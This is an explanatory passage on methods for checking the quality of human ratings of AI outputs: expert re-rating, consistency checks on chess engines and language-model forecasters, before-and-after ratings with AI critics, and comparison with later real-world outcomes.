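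Studies that try to improve human ratings, such as the one by Riley and colleagues, still have to rely on agreement and similar signs of quality. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure annotation quality objectively.

### Experts with far more time

The most direct check is to have better raters repeat some of the work slowly. They find errors that the first raters missed through haste or lack of skill, as when professionals overturned crowd workers' ranking of Chinese–English translations.

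Such ratings are expensive. Popov and colleagues' specialists earned twice the hourly wage of the study's control group and took about 2.6 times as long per rating, so each rating cost roughly five times as much. At their median pace, rating all 3,976 translations would take them about 420 hours.

Having experts re-rate only a random sample saves money, but the sample has to include outputs in which the first raters found no errors. If experts see only the flagged outputs, they will find the false alarms but few of the missed errors.

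When experts confirm the first ratings, the outputs may be good, or the experts may also be unable to recognise the remaining errors. Varying how long the experts have would help a little to distinguish these cases. If they find many more real errors in 30 minutes than in six, some errors probably remain even after 30. If the number found stops rising with more time, they have either found nearly all the errors or reached the limit of what they can recognise.

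### Consistency tests

People can detect some mistakes without knowing the right answer, because two contradictory answers can't both be true. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies this idea to Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. But in 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, it changed the program's evaluation by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). A beginner can tell that at least one of the two evaluations is wrong, though not which one.

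They ran similar tests on forecasts. For instance, the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 100%. GPT-4's totals were off by more than 20 percentage points on 10.9% of such pairs.

These tests examine AI systems, but researchers could adapt them to raters. Suppose an AI system answers that drug X lowers blood pressure more than drug Y, but gives the opposite answer when the question is reworded. If raters accept both answers, they have accepted at least one false answer, and researchers can detect this without knowing which drug works better. If raters accept both answers in 30 of 100 contradictory pairs, they have accepted at least 30 false answers.

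Consistency tests take little human effort because programs can generate most of the questions. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tested most of its forecasting systems on 5,000 sets of related questions, then compared each system's consistency with its accuracy on events whose outcomes were known. It measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A positive correlation in the table means more consistent systems were also more accurate.

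| Rule | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A happens) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Some rules were therefore useful signs of accuracy, while others were almost useless or misleading. Paleka and colleagues note that they tested a limited selection of systems and that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on stock market forecasts and also found that the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate.

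But a wrong belief can be consistent. A forecaster who gives 90% to an event and 10% to its opposite obeys the rule that the two must add up to 100%, even if the event never happens. In that case, a forecaster who gives 30% and 60% comes closer to the truth despite breaking the rule. A forecaster who always answers 50% passes several of the tests.

Developers can also improve consistency directly, which makes it a weaker sign of accuracy. Paleka and colleagues built a program that adjusts a model's forecasts to fit one or two of the rules. The forecasts broke those rules less often but didn't reliably become more accurate or more consistent with other rules. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a model trained to forecast accurately became more consistent on most rules but less consistent on negation. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) sets out to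 impose consistency without making forecasts less accurate. If developers can do that with any model, both good and bad forecasters will pass the consistency tests.

Fluri and colleagues warn that mistakes can remain even when a check finds no inconsistency. Raters who share a false belief and apply it consistently would pass such a check.

### Ratings before and after help

Raters can also judge the same outputs twice, first alone and then with help, such as a checklist or an AI critic's objections. If the ranking changes, at least one of the two sets of ratings is wrong. This can reveal errors that raters recognise only with help. The written checks for difficult translations may have revealed errors of this kind.

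False objections can show how often raters merely believe the helper. Suppose raters accept 40% of an AI critic's objections, but also accept 25% of objections that researchers know to be false. If they accept every valid objection, the share of the critic's objections that are valid is:

(0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20

Half of the objections that raters accepted would then be false.

The method at least doubles the number of ratings, and the help can be expensive if people have to write it. The method also can't reveal an error that the helper doesn't know about, or one that raters can't confirm even after hearing the objection. Sandwiching experiments can expose such errors, but only while there are experts who know the answer.

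### Outcomes that arrive later

Once an election is over, researchers can check a forecast against the result without needing anyone to judge it. If they recorded beforehand which of two forecasts raters found more convincing, they can also see whether the raters chose the more accurate one. Outcomes can therefore expose errors that no rater, expert or AI critic could have found at the time. They can also show which easier methods to trust, as they did for the consistency rules in the table.

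The main drawback is the wait for results. Paleka and colleagues wrote 900 questions about events up to 2028, and by then developers will have replaced the tested models. Questions about the past give faster results, but a model may have seen the answers in its training data.

Researchers also need many outcomes, because a good forecast can turn out wrong by chance. Suppose each event in a set has a 60% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 60% every time has an expected Brier score of 0.24, while one who says 50% has 0.25. Researchers would need about 750 independent events to tell the two apart reliably, by the same standard as in the earlier calculation for votes.

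Some outcomes are hard to observe. If raters approve a program with a hidden security flaw, an intruder may exploit it for years before anyone notices. A forecast can also change the outcome, as when a warning leads people to prevent the predicted event.

Some decisions also prevent anyone from observing the outcome. Fluri and colleagues point out that nobody can check a prediction that a suspect will commit another crime if the suspect is in jail. Similarly, when raters reject an AI system's advice, nobody finds out what would have happened if people had followed it. Researchers could act on a random sample of the rejected advice to find out, but only where a mistake would do little harm.
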